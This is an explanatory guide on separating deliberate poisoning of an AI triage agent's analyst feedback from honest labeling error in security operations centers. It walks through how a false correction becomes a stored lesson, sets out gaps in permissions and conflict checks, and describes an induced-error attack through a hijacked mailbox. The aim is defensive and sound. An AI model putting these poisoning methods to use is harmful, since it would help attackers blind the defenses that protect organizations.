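# How to tell deliberate feedback poisoning from ordinary labeling error in security operations

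## How analyst feedback reaches an AI triage system, and how it goes wrong

A security operations center (SOC) is a team of analysts who watch an organization's computers, accounts and cloud services for signs of attack and respond to what they find. Security tools send the analysts an alert when something in the logs may point to a compromise. To triage an alert, an analyst gathers context, judges whether the activity was malicious and closes the alert with a verdict, called the disposition.

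AI systems now do part of the triage, and some use analyst feedback (dispositions, corrections and comments) to change their later verdicts. One wrong correction can then make the system mishandle many later alerts. Most wrong corrections happen because analysts are in a hurry, disagree about how to classify an alert, or know too little about the business they are protecting. Wrong or inconsistent labels made without harmful intent are called label noise. But an attacker also has a motive to make labels wrong, because a system that has learned from a false correction may close the alert on the attacker's next email. Manipulating feedback for that purpose is called feedback poisoning. There is little published evidence on poisoned analyst feedback, and most of what researchers know about bad labels comes from spam filtering, crowdsourcing and general machine learning.

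### Alerts, dispositions and benign triggers

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a SOC at Sophos, a security company whose analysts triage alerts for many client organizations. Over six months, 1,202,868 alerts remained after software had removed duplicates and applied filtering rules, and about 13 percent of them went into an investigation. Triage times run from about one minute at the 5th percentile to sixteen at the 95th, so analysts reach many dispositions within a few minutes. Analysts at such a company also switch between clients all day and often cannot see how a given client does business.

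The basic dispositions are true positive, for malicious activity, and false positive, for a false alarm. Many alerts fit neither. For example, an organization may run its own vulnerability scanner, a program that probes machines for weaknesses much as an intruder would. A rule that detects probing will correctly fire on the scanner, even though the probing is authorized. An alert that fires correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation is called a benign trigger. Strictly speaking, it differs from a false positive, in which the rule misidentifies the activity.

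In practice people blur the two. Turcotte and colleagues use "false positive" for categories of alert that tend not to lead to real incidents, which covers both. This matters when a system learns from the label. If an analyst closes a scanner alert as a false positive, the system has to infer whether the analyst meant "this scanner is ours," a fact about one host, or "probing is harmless," a dangerous generalization. Two analysts can also label the same scanner alert differently without either being mistaken about the facts.

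### One correction, step by step

Microsoft introduced the Phishing Triage Agent, which handles emails that employees report as suspicious, in March 2025 and declared it generally available that November. According to Microsoft figures cited in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, 90 percent of those reports turn out to be harmless, and an analyst can need up to half an hour to establish that for one email. Microsoft has since extended the agent to identity and cloud alerts and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent, but according to Microsoft's documentation, feedback still works only for email and collaboration alerts. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that the Triage Agent in its new Perception platform can triage about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical queue. A team that has moved to Perception should confirm in its own portal that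 the steps below still apply.

When an employee reports an email, the agent examines the text, links and attachments and reaches a verdict. The incident stays open for an analyst if the verdict is True Positive, but the agent resolves the alert itself if the verdict is False Positive. An attacker therefore wants a False Positive verdict, because then no analyst has to review the email.

An analyst who disagrees with a verdict can correct it, and can also teach the agent, as follows.

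1. The analyst opens the incident, reads the agent's verdict and reasoning, and selects "Change classification".
2. The analyst picks the new classification and writes a reason for the change. Saving at this point only logs the reason for audit. The agent's later behavior stays as it was.
3. To go further, the analyst ticks "Use this feedback to teach the agent". Each alert allows this once, and the only classifications the agent can learn from are True Positive (phishing) and False Positive (not malicious).
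4. The analyst selects "Evaluate feedback". The agent turns the comment into a lesson, a rule or fact for use on similar emails, and displays it as a preview.
5. The same evaluation checks that the comment is relevant to the email at hand and does not conflict with earlier feedback on a similar one.
6. If the preview matches what the analyst meant, the analyst saves it, and the lesson enters the agent's memory.

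When a similar email arrives later, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict. A lesson is therefore weaker than a block list or allow list, though Microsoft gives no figure for its weight.

Step 3 has no option for a benign trigger. For example, an employee might sensibly report a practice phishing email from the company's own training program. The email was authorized, but an analyst who wants to teach the agent has to choose between "phishing" and "not malicious".

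Step 5 also does not test whether a comment is true. A false comment can be about the right email and agree with everything already in memory. Microsoft advises analysts to name concrete details such as the sender, subject or recipients, and to avoid vague phrases like "authorized providers". This is sound advice for honest feedback, but an attacker would follow it too, because a lesson that names one domain as legitimate gives the attacker what they need and affects little else.

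The conflict check may favor whichever feedback was submitted first. If a false lesson is already in memory and a second analyst submits correct feedback on a similar email, the check can flag the correct feedback as the conflicting one. The second analyst can then rewrite the comment until it no longer conflicts, or get the older lesson rejected, which requires a higher level of access.

### Who may teach, who may reject, and what remains on file

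To teach the agent, a user needs at least the permissions the agent holds. Microsoft lists five: read access to Security Copilot, basic security data, email metadata and email content, plus the right to manage alerts. An analyst who triages phishing reports is likely to need most of these anyway. To reject a lesson, a user must be a Security Administrator in Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service. Many more accounts can therefore teach the agent than can undo what it was taught. The documented steps also include no approval by a second person, so the analyst who writes the comment also judges the preview and saves it.

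For each correction, the feedback page shows the agent's original classification, the user's change, the user's comment as written, the lesson the agent derived from it, the user's name, the submission date, and identifiers for the feedback, the alert and the incident. It also shows a status. "In use" means the lesson is in memory and affects triage. "Conflict" means the lesson clashed with earlier feedback. "Not in use" means either that the user never offered the comment for teaching or that an administrator rejected the lesson.

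Microsoft's list of fields doesn't include the device or session used to make the correction, or what the analyst looked at beforehand. An investigator has to find those in other logs, using the alert identifier and the date to search. Administrators can reject lessons only one at a time, so cleaning up after an account that submitted many corrections is slow. Removing the agent deletes all its feedback but not the history of triaged incidents, so a team that removes it in response to suspected poisoning destroys the best record of what happened.

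### Other routes from a disposition to a later verdict

Many systems have no lessons to read. The AACT system at Sophos is a classifier, a statistical model that predicts from past dispositions whether an analyst would investigate a new alert, and engineers update it by retraining it on newer ones. Dispositions also reach it by a faster path. For each category of alert, AACT computes

investigation rate = alerts that analysts sent to investigation ÷ all alerts that analysts resolved

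over the past day, the past week and the past month. The counts behind these rates lag the analysts' work by five minutes at most, and Turcotte and colleagues found that a category's rate at the client in question influenced the prediction more than any other input.

Suppose analysts resolved ten alerts of one category at one client last week and investigated four of them, a rate of 0.4. If they then wrongly close six more, the rate falls to 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, and the next alert of that category scores closer to the threshold below which AACT closes alerts automatically, even though nobody has retrained the model. AACT also computes the rates across all clients, so closures at one client slightly shift the scores at the others. The engineers exclude AACT's own closures from its training data, which stops the model from learning from its own predictions but leaves the analysts' dispositions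 as its only labels.

A further route is to rewrite an agent's written instructions in the light of past closures, as the research system REFINE does.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether feedback reaches the system at all. Microsoft sells a separate triage agent for insider risk, which sorts alerts about employees who may be leaking data. According to Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, when an analyst moves an alert from "Needs Attention" to "Less Urgent", that change affects how the agent triages later alerts for the same user and policy. This would make the feedback an attractive target, since one reclassification could lower the priority of later alerts about that person. But Microsoft's *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025) says that feedback goes to the company and does not enter the agent's memory. The two documents may describe different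 versions of the agent. A team that runs it should test whether feedback changes its verdicts, because if it doesn't, attackers can't poison the agent that way.

### Four causes, one record

The following case is invented. An employee in the finance department reports an email about an unpaid invoice, sent from northgate-billing.example. The agent classifies it as phishing. Eleven minutes later the feedback page has this entry:

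| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's classification | True Positive (phishing) |
| User's change | False Positive (not malicious) |
| Comment | Invoice notices from northgate-billing.example come from our new billing supplier and are legitimate. |
| Lesson | Invoice notices from northgate-billing.example are not malicious. |
| Status | In use |
| User | D. Marsh |
| Submitted | May 14 |

The domain belongs to an attacker, so the label is wrong. At least four stories lead to it.

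In the first, Marsh made an honest error. The company does have a new supplier with a similar name, it was the end of a shift, and nine out of ten reported emails are harmless.

Marsh may instead be a malicious insider, who knew what the domain was and typed the comment in exchange for money.

Alternatively, an attacker may have signed in with Marsh's stolen credentials, changed the classification and written the comment while Marsh was at home and never saw the alert. The user field records which account was used, not who used it.

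The remaining story is one of induced error, in which an analyst gives a wrong label in good faith because an attacker has arranged the evidence. A week earlier, the attacker took over a mailbox in the purchasing department and used it to tell colleagues about a new billing supplier. The attacker also sent a few harmless newsletters from the domain so that the mail logs would show a history without complaints. Marsh searches the logs, finds the announcement and the newsletters, and wrongly concludes that the agent made a mistake. Skipping the search and leaving the agent's verdict alone would have avoided the error.

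The entry would be the same in all four stories, including the wording of the comment. Evidence to tell them apart has to come from sign-in logs, other labels by the same account, other emails from the domain, or the purchasing mailbox.

An investigator has to establish both whether the person who entered the label acted in good faith and whether an attacker shaped what that person saw. Asking whether the analyst meant to do harm is enough to distinguish honest error from an insider's sabotage. With a small adjustment, it also covers the stolen account, where the harm was deliberate but the analyst did not do it. It does not identify induced error. Marsh is honest and the sign-in is genuine, and an interview would confirm both, but the attacker still caused the false label. An investigator who stops after clearing the analyst will classify the case as honest error, and may even delete the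 false lesson while leaving the purchasing mailbox under the attacker's control.

Induced error also requires the least access to the triage system of the three attacks. The insider and the thief need an account with the right to teach the agent, while an attacker who arranges evidence needs no account in the security portal. Limiting who may teach the agent therefore does not stop this attack.

The boundary of this category is blurry. Every phishing email is made to look legitimate, so in a loose sense an attacker has arranged the evidence whenever an analyst falls for one. A workable test is whether the attacker prepared anything beyond the email itself that would help it pass an analyst's review. The announcement from purchasing meets this test, but a well-copied logo does not. The attacker may also have wanted only to get this one email through, without knowing that the system stores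 lessons from analyst feedback. By the strict definition that is not feedback poisoning, which requires an intention to change later verdicts, but the stored lesson is the same and does the same damage.

### Where the errors fall

The four causes describe why a label is wrong. Researchers who study label noise instead classify errors by which cases they affect. Here, *x* is everything observable about an email, *y* is its true class (phishing or harmless), and *e* is the probability that the recorded label differs from *y*.

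- **Random noise:** *e* is the same for every email, as if analysts occasionally clicked the wrong button.
- **Class-dependent noise:** *e* depends on *y* alone. Analysts might mark phishing as harmless more often than the reverse, but be equally likely to miss any one phishing email as any other.
- **Case-dependent noise:** *e* depends on *x* as well, so that some emails attract more errors than others of the same class. Machine-learning papers usually call this instance-dependent noise.

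Similar numbers of labeling errors can have different effects, depending on which emails are mislabeled. Suppose analysts label 1,000 reported emails, of which 100 are phishing and 900 are harmless. Random noise at 2 percent produces 20 wrong labels, with 2 phishing emails marked harmless and 18 harmless emails marked phishing. If the noise instead depends on class, at 10 percent for phishing and 1 percent for harmless mail, the total is 19, but analysts miss 10 phishing emails instead of 2. Now suppose that 20 of the phishing emails imitate supplier invoices, and that analysts miss 9 of those and only 1 of the other 80. Both totals stay the same, but the miss rate is 45 percent for fake invoices and just over 1 percent for other phishing emails. A system that learns from these labels will be poor at catching fake invoices.

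Poisoned labels would most likely follow the case-dependent pattern, with errors on the attacker's emails and correct labels elsewhere. Much honest error probably does too. For example, analysts who have never seen the supplier list will repeatedly mislabel supplier invoices. A patient insider could also mislabel a few unrelated cases to make the labels that help the attack less conspicuous.

The overall error rate is a poor warning sign because a single wrong label may be enough to mislead an agent that stores lessons. Marsh's correction would add one wrong label to the thousand, raising the error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

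## Measure how often honest analysts are wrong

An investigator who finds that D. Marsh's label is wrong still needs to know how common such mistakes are. If analysts at the company misjudge four in ten fake supplier invoices, one more such mistake is weak evidence of an attack. To judge this, the investigator needs a baseline error rate, which is the share of labels that an independent reviewer finds wrong when nobody suspects manipulation. A SOC has to measure its own rate because published figures are too few and too far removed from everyday triage. Those for PhishTank, for example, describe volunteers who vote on suspected phishing pages.

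### Why honest analysts record wrong labels

Many wrong labels result from the menu analysts have to choose from. *Talkin’ SMAC*, a blog post from the security company Rapid7, separates four questions about an alert: whether anyone has dealt with it (status), whether the activity was malicious (malice), whether somebody needs to act (action), and what else is known, such as whether it was part of a test (context). According to the post, most alert consoles combine several of these questions in a single menu.

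In the post's main example, Microsoft Word starts a disguised command that tries to download and run a file. Network logs show that the download failed because someone had sinkholed the attacker's domain (redirected its traffic to a harmless server). The engineer who maintains the detection rule wants the label "malicious", because the rule worked. The customer has nothing to clean up and would prefer "benign". If the SOC's policy is to label such cases "benign" and it trains a model on a year of those labels, the model learns that disguised download commands are harmless, even though every analyst followed the policy.

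In Rapid7's second example, a SOC introduces software that drafts a report to the customer whenever an analyst selects "malicious". Some customers don't want reports about minor unwanted programs, so analysts select "benign" to stop them. The analysts know that these labels are false, but they mean no harm. Showing that someone knowingly entered a false label is therefore not enough to prove poisoning. Because Rapid7's examples are hypothetical, they illustrate how such errors arise but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

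Analysts also lack business context. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, an outside address that made apparent attack attempts on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up for testing. Scanning alerts also came from 384 internal addresses, some of which belonged to web crawlers or to scanners that other departments ran without properly telling the SOC.

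Haste is a plausible cause of error, given that analysts at Sophos finish some triage in about a minute, but few measurements of its effect exist. Bulk closure also makes errors harder to count. An analyst who selects 200 similar alerts and closes them together makes one decision, but if it is wrong, the database gains 200 wrong labels within a second. This looks like a sudden burst of errors if a SOC counts only labels, so it should count decisions as well.

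Labeling standards also change. If a SOC decides in June that blocked attacks no longer count as true positives, its labels from May will conflict with those from July, even though no analyst made a mistake. A dated record of the labeling policy lets a reviewer judge each label by the rules in force at the time.

The remaining cause is an analyst who accepts an AI verdict without checking it, and so adopts the AI's mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common designs for an AI triage agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Each design dismissed at least 40.4 percent of the alerts that came from attacks. They then built a sixth design to correct the weaknesses they had found, and it dismissed 3.1 percent.

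It is less clear how often analysts would let such verdicts through. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an experiment in which people classified intrusion alerts, some of them with an AI assistant's help. Each set of four alerts included one false alarm and one attack that the AI had misclassified. This is a good design for measuring unchecked acceptance, but 12 of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system, so the results are weak evidence about working analysts. Ordinary records don't show the rate either, because a disposition that matches the AI's verdict looks the same whether or not the analyst checked it.

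### What counts as a wrong label

The NCSA study best shows what a SOC's alerts consist of. Yang and colleagues obtained 115,617,526 alerts that the center's network monitoring tool produced between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020. They also had the SOC's forensic reports on 227 successful attacks over twenty years, 11 of which happened during the period the alerts cover. To determine why alerts fired, they used the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onward, because by then the SOC had a system that automatically blocked addresses behaving like attackers.

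| Category | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | The rule fired correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Undetermined | No cause could be established with confidence | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers counted an alert as an attack attempt if the automatic system had blocked it and it was not a benign trigger. To identify benign triggers, they went through every type of alert with two SOC analysts and wrote rules that matched only clear cases, so the true share of benign triggers is probably higher. Because these categories did not come from analysts' dispositions, the study has no error rate for analysts. Its figure for true attacks is also based on only three attacks, which produced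 all 1,114 alerts, and a single compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of them.

The categories make it hard to say what a wrong label is. Suppose the system blocks an outsider's malicious attempt to guess passwords. An analyst judging whether the detection rule was right will record a true positive, while one judging whether the organization has an incident will close the alert as harmless.

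SOCs differ on whether a failed attack counts as an incident. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, worked with a SOC that labels an alert as an incident only if the attack succeeded. They suspect that the people who labeled an earlier dataset for the same kind of research also counted failed attacks. At NCSA, switching from one convention to the other would change the correct label for more than a quarter of all alerts. These changes would probably far outnumber the analysts' real mistakes.

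Published labeling schemes also disagree about penetration testers, who are hired to attack a network with its owner's permission. Yang and colleagues count 2.7 million alerts from such testers as benign triggers. Rapid7 would reserve "benign" for normal use and record such a test as malicious, with a note about the context. An analyst with the same understanding of the facts could therefore be right under one scheme and wrong under the other.

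A quarter of the alerts were undetermined, so reviewers who must choose between "malicious" and "benign" will sometimes guess, and their guesses will affect the measured error rate. It is better to let reviewers answer "undetermined" and to report a range. If they find 3 labels in 100 wrong and cannot decide on another 24, the error rate is between 3 and 27 percent.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

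A SOC that doesn't know the correct labels can still measure how often its analysts disagree. If two analysts apply the same standard to the same alert and choose different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. It can be much higher, because analysts may agree on a wrong label.

The raw percentage of agreement flatters analysts when most alerts are harmless. Two people who close nearly everything as benign will agree nearly all the time, even if they have no shared idea of what an attack looks like. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

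κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two analysts would agree if each assigned "benign" and "malicious" at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

In this invented case, analysts A and B each label the same 1,000 alerts:

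| | B: benign | B: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: benign** | 960 | 15 | 975 |
| **A: malicious** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total** | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 alerts, or 97 percent. Each calls 97.5 percent of alerts benign and 2.5 percent malicious, so chance agreement is 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.970 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.38 using unrounded figures. As the table shows, kappa is so low because the analysts agreed on only 10 of the 40 alerts that at least one of them called malicious.

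If A's labels stay the same and B closes all 1,000 alerts as benign, agreement rises to 97.5 percent but kappa falls to zero.

Kappa needs an uncertainty interval. In the first case, a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 even with 1,000 alerts, because so few of them are malicious. Smaller samples give wider intervals. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks to AI applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. For the 17 items, a weighted version of kappa was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data cannot rule out chance agreement.

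### What agreement studies have found

It is hard to find published data on how often working analysts agree on how to classify real alerts. The closest is from *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 794 simulated cloud incidents that Amazon engineers built to test AI agents. One of five experienced security engineers labeled each case as a true or false positive, and a second reviewed it. The labeler and reviewer agreed on 94.2 percent of triage decisions, with a kappa of 0.87.

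This agreement is probably higher than a busy SOC would achieve. The second engineer reviewed an existing label, and the paper does not say that the review was blind. It also mentions disagreement on about 8 percent of cases, which doesn't quite fit with 94.2 percent agreement. It gives the same pair of figures for a different exercise, in which analysts scored investigation reports. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, and about 60 percent of the simulated cases are attacks. If two analysts agreed on 94.2 percent of alerts in a queue where each called only 5 percent malicious, their kappa would be about 0.39. A SOC should therefore keep the full table of labels and be wary of comparing its kappa with one from a different mix of alerts.

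Begimher and colleagues also estimate that experienced analysts working under time pressure detect 85 to 90 percent of real attacks and correctly reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. That would mean they miss 10 to 15 percent of attacks and wrongly escalate 20 to 30 percent of harmless alerts. They attribute these ranges to operational data from SOCs but give no sample size, so the ranges are useful for planning a measurement but too weak to replace one.

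Teuwen and colleagues measured how often experts agreed on which earlier events were relevant to an alert. They were testing whether DeepCASE, a system that classifies an alert using earlier events on the same machine, gave weight to the right events. An expert from the SOC scored how relevant each earlier event was to an alert, and a second expert independently scored a random 11 percent of the same cases. The two gave identical scores in about 40 percent of those cases and very different scores in about 20 percent. All the alerts came from known attacks, so the experts were not deciding whether an alert was malicious.

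Their result still matters for systems that learn from comments, because two analysts can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and an agent that turns those reasons into lessons may learn something different from each. The experts had the most trouble when none of the earlier events was relevant. An analyst who must write a reason in that situation may settle for a poor one.

Tsegai and colleagues looked for contradictions in the data. For each of 225 attack alerts, they masked the time and process number and searched for an otherwise identical log line with the opposite label. Three alerts had one. The labels came from annotations of a recorded attack scenario, so the result doesn't measure how consistent people are, but it does show that in a few cases nobody could choose the right label from the log line alone. A SOC can run the same search on its own closed alerts with little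 effort. Each contradictory pair is either an inconsistency or a case in which the analyst knew something that the log doesn't contain.

Trained people can disagree about alerts quite often without anyone interfering. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) offers a rough comparison from medicine. Pairs of clinicians in one group agreed on 61 to 73 percent of their answers to one question about patient alerts, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.45.

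### How a SOC can measure its own rate

The first part of the measurement is a blind second review of past dispositions.

1. **Write the standard down.** Decide how to label failed attacks and authorized tests, and ask whether the activity was malicious separately from whether anyone needed to respond.
2. **Draw a random sample of closed alerts.** Include alerts that the AI closed. Draw separately from each type of alert so that uncommon types are represented, and weight the results accordingly when calculating an overall rate. Use a period and accounts that nobody suspects, because undetected poisoning in the sample would raise the baseline and make later poisoning look ordinary.
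3. **Hide the first answer.** The reviewer should see the evidence but not the original disposition, the comment, the analyst's name or the AI's verdict.
4. **Add duplicate cases.** Show some alerts to several analysts, and show some to the same analyst again a few weeks later with the names and times changed. This separates disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.
5. **Send disagreements to a third analyst,** who also works blind and may answer "undetermined".
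6. **Record agreement before anyone discusses the cases.**

*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) reports that two researchers classifying the faults of code-checking tools had an agreement (kappa) of about 0.5 in each of the first three rounds, and reached 1.0 after discussion. The 0.5 is closer to how analysts behave when they work alone.

Double review takes a lot of work, but it can be limited to a sample. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) had more than a thousand alerts from one software-testing tool to review. Two researchers independently reviewed at least 40 alerts from each of the tool's seven runs, or every alert if a run had fewer than 40, and used their agreement to decide whether to keep reviewing in pairs. Small samples limit what one can conclude, however. If reviewers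 check 300 labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

Blind review has two weaknesses that a larger sample of the same kind won't fix. One is that real attacks are rare. At NCSA's rate of 0.01 percent, a random sample of 1,000 alerts would contain, on average, 0.1 alerts from successful attacks, and a SOC would have to review about 100,000 alerts to expect ten such alerts. A random sample can show how often analysts raise false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they dismiss successful attacks.

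The other weakness is that the reviewer sees the same evidence as the first analyst. In the invented case, a second analyst checking Marsh's work would find the same announcement from the purchasing department and harmless newsletters. They would probably agree that the domain was legitimate, so the review would count an induced error as a correct label.

### Building a gold set

A gold set, a protected collection of cases whose labels someone has verified independently, addresses both weaknesses. An invoice email can be verified by calling the supplier on a number from the signed contract, and a scan by asking the machine's owner. Expert opinion is a common substitute. In the experiment described in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), two senior SOC analysts validated the correct answers in advance. That is reasonable for a technical alert, but an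 announcement from a hijacked mailbox can still fool both analysts.

Attack cases can come from past incidents or staged attacks. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) presents a method for injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC's monitoring and scoring what analysts report, such as the addresses of the attacker and the victims. The injected traffic has to blend in. Teuwen and colleagues added ten replayed attacks to real data from an educational institution, mapped the traffic to the institution's address range, and checked each of the 616 resulting alerts for signs of the injection.

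Harmless cases need as much care, since they should look suspicious but still be provably benign. Those used by Begimher and colleagues included legitimate administrative work that resembles an attack. Their engineers rejected about 15 percent of the AI-generated variations in the benchmark because the sequence of events was unrealistic or left too little evidence.

The SOC should then mix a few gold cases into the normal queue without telling the analysts which they are. People who know they are being tested may take more care than they would at the end of a shift. The proportion of attacks may matter too, so adding too many to the queue could change the behavior the SOC is trying to measure. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an experiment to test whether the proportion matters, in which 51 people each classified 50 alerts with known answers. False alarms made up 50 percent of the alerts for about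 half of the participants and 86 percent for the rest.

The AI must not learn from planted cases. In a system like the one at Sophos, closures affect the investigation rates within minutes, so the SOC has to exclude planted alerts from those rates as well as from the training data. Some planted cases should also carry a wrong AI verdict. The share of these verdicts that analysts accept shows how much they rely on the AI without checking it.

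Here are invented results from 200 gold cases:

| Type of email and shift | Phishing marked harmless | Harmless marked phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoice, day | 4 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Supplier invoice, night | 8 of 20 | 1 of 30 |
| Password reset, day | 1 of 20 | 1 of 30 |
| Password reset, night | 1 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| **All** | **14 of 80** | **6 of 120** |

Analysts made 20 errors in 200 cases, but that overall rate of 10 percent would be a poor baseline for Marsh's label. If Marsh made the correction on a night shift, the relevant error rate is 8 in 20, or 40 percent, and the mistake would not be unusual. The same kind of mistake would be much more surprising for a phishing email about a password reset, where the error rate is 1 in 20.

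Each direction of error needs its own baseline, because a combined rate can hide an increase in the one that helps an attacker. Splitting the baselines by shift is also worthwhile because staffing varies. Yang and colleagues found that the NCSA team discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., although more of the attacks began outside working hours. The finding is about discovery rather than labeling, but a thinly staffed night shift could affect both.

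Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases in each group. If a group has 8 errors in 20 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 61 percent. A SOC should collect gold cases over several months and split the results only into groups large enough to give useful estimates. It can also estimate error rates for individual analysts by using statistical models to compare analysts who labeled the same cases.

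### Attacks that raised no alert

These rates all describe what analysts do with the alerts they receive. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with their alert data, 4 raised no relevant network alert. The owners of the compromised accounts noticed two of these, and the SOC learned of the other two from another tool or another group. Even the attack that produced 1,101 alerts raised none until the intruder had taken over the server and begun scanning other machines, so it might have raised none at all without the scanning.

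If analysts had labeled every alert from the other seven attacks correctly, a review of closed alerts would have found no missed attacks, even though the monitoring missed 4 of 11. A review of reported phishing emails has the same gap, because it omits any email that no employee reported. Rules that suppress alerts before an analyst or an AI system sees them also create this gap.

A SOC can find some of these cases by working backward from confirmed incidents, including those that users or outsiders reported. For each incident, it should check whether an alert fired, whether a rule suppressed it, and who or what closed it. If an alert fired and an analyst dismissed it, the case counts toward the analysts' error rate and is a good candidate for the gold set. If no alert fired, detection failed, and no analyst mislabeled anything.

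## Establish how likely deliberate manipulation is

Honest error may easily explain Marsh's label, but the investigator also needs to compare the baseline error rate with how often anyone poisons feedback. That frequency gives the prior probability of manipulation, meaning how likely it is before the investigator looks at the details of the case. No published figure seems to exist for analyst feedback, so a team has to estimate its own from cases in related systems, intrusions into security consoles, experiments on AI agents and one attempt to count incidents.

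### Spam votes and mutated ransomware

The best-documented feedback poisoning concerns email. Webmail providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and use these votes to adjust their filters. Elie Bursztein of Google reported that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to throw off the Gmail filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't give the number of accounts involved or the effect on the filter, so the case shows that attackers try this repeatedly, but not that it works.

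*Spam or ham?*, an earlier study by Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), gives a better idea of the scale. It analyzed four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers used large numbers of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the sending addresses stay in use for longer. The researchers' detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. They report that it was nearly ten times as effective as earlier methods for finding hijacked accounts, so a provider that relied on those methods would have missed most of the manipulation.

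Webmail differs from a SOC in two ways that affect the estimate in opposite directions. Anyone can open a webmail account or buy a stolen one, but teaching a triage agent directly requires an account with security permissions at the victim's company, which should make attacks on any one SOC much rarer. However, a webmail provider learns from so many votes that spammers have to vote in bulk, which makes them easier to notice, whereas an agent that stores lessons may change its behavior after a single correction.

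Attackers also use feedback to get harmless things treated as bad. In Bursztein's example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. In a SOC, someone could mark ordinary mail as phishing until analysts stopped trusting the agent.

The VirusTotal poisoning case is closer to security operations but harder to interpret. It appears in ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, and security companies use those files to improve their products. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. According to Hack Liberty's copy of MITRE's original summary, the samples shared between 74 and 98 percent of their code and had the same compile time. Someone had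 used a tool that rewrites a program's code to turn one file into many variants.

Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, which preserves another part of MITRE's text, also says that several vendors began to classify the files as the ransomware family, although most of the files would not run. AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says only that the variants did not always run. A broken copy of ransomware is still derived from ransomware, so whether the label was wrong depends on whether the standard requires a file to run.

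PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS record, classes the case as a real incident with an unknown actor, and PromptRiskDB elsewhere dates it to 2020. Either a criminal trying to confuse malware classifiers or someone trying out the code-rewriting tool could have produced this evidence. The case is therefore weak evidence of deliberate poisoning, though it is good evidence that outsiders can feed misleading samples to security products without an account at any of the companies affected.

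### Intruders who reached the console

Ransomware criminals have already used a hijacked account to close alerts. Huntress' *Plain Text Passwords* describes an attack on a customer of the company, which monitors other organizations' computers. Attackers using the Akira ransomware got in through the customer's SonicWall remote-access device. On a security engineer's desktop they found a text file of recovery codes, which let a user sign in without the usual second factor. They signed in to the customer's Huntress portal as the engineer, closed active incident reports, ordered the release of computers that Huntress had isolated, and began to uninstall its monitoring software. Help Net Security's *Ransomware attackers used incorrectly stored recovery codes to disable EDR agents* covered the case in September 2025.

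Huntress analysts became suspicious because the engineer's account was resolving reports during a ransomware attack. They contacted the customer, who confirmed that none of its staff had resolved them. The portal's logs then showed a sign-in from an IP address that Huntress already associated with other SonicWall intrusions.

The Akira attackers closed reports to hide an attack already under way. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines poisoning as changing data or labels to plant a weakness in a model, which takes effect later. Huntress mentions no system that learned from the closures, so this was not feedback poisoning. Still, the case shows that real intruders obtain the access needed to poison feedback through a stolen account, and that they see some value in false closures.

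The distinction would be less clear in a SOC whose triage system learns from dispositions. If the same attackers had closed alerts at a company using a classifier like AACT, they would have lowered its investigation rates and made its predictions less accurate, without knowing that it learned from their actions. A SOC recovering from a console intrusion should therefore remove the intruder's dispositions from its training data and any running rates, whatever the intruder intended.

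The Akira attackers were also easy to catch because they closed reports that Huntress was actively working on. Someone who wanted to teach an agent a false lesson could wait for a quiet week and submit one plausible correction. Known console intrusions therefore probably overrepresent attacks that are easy to detect.

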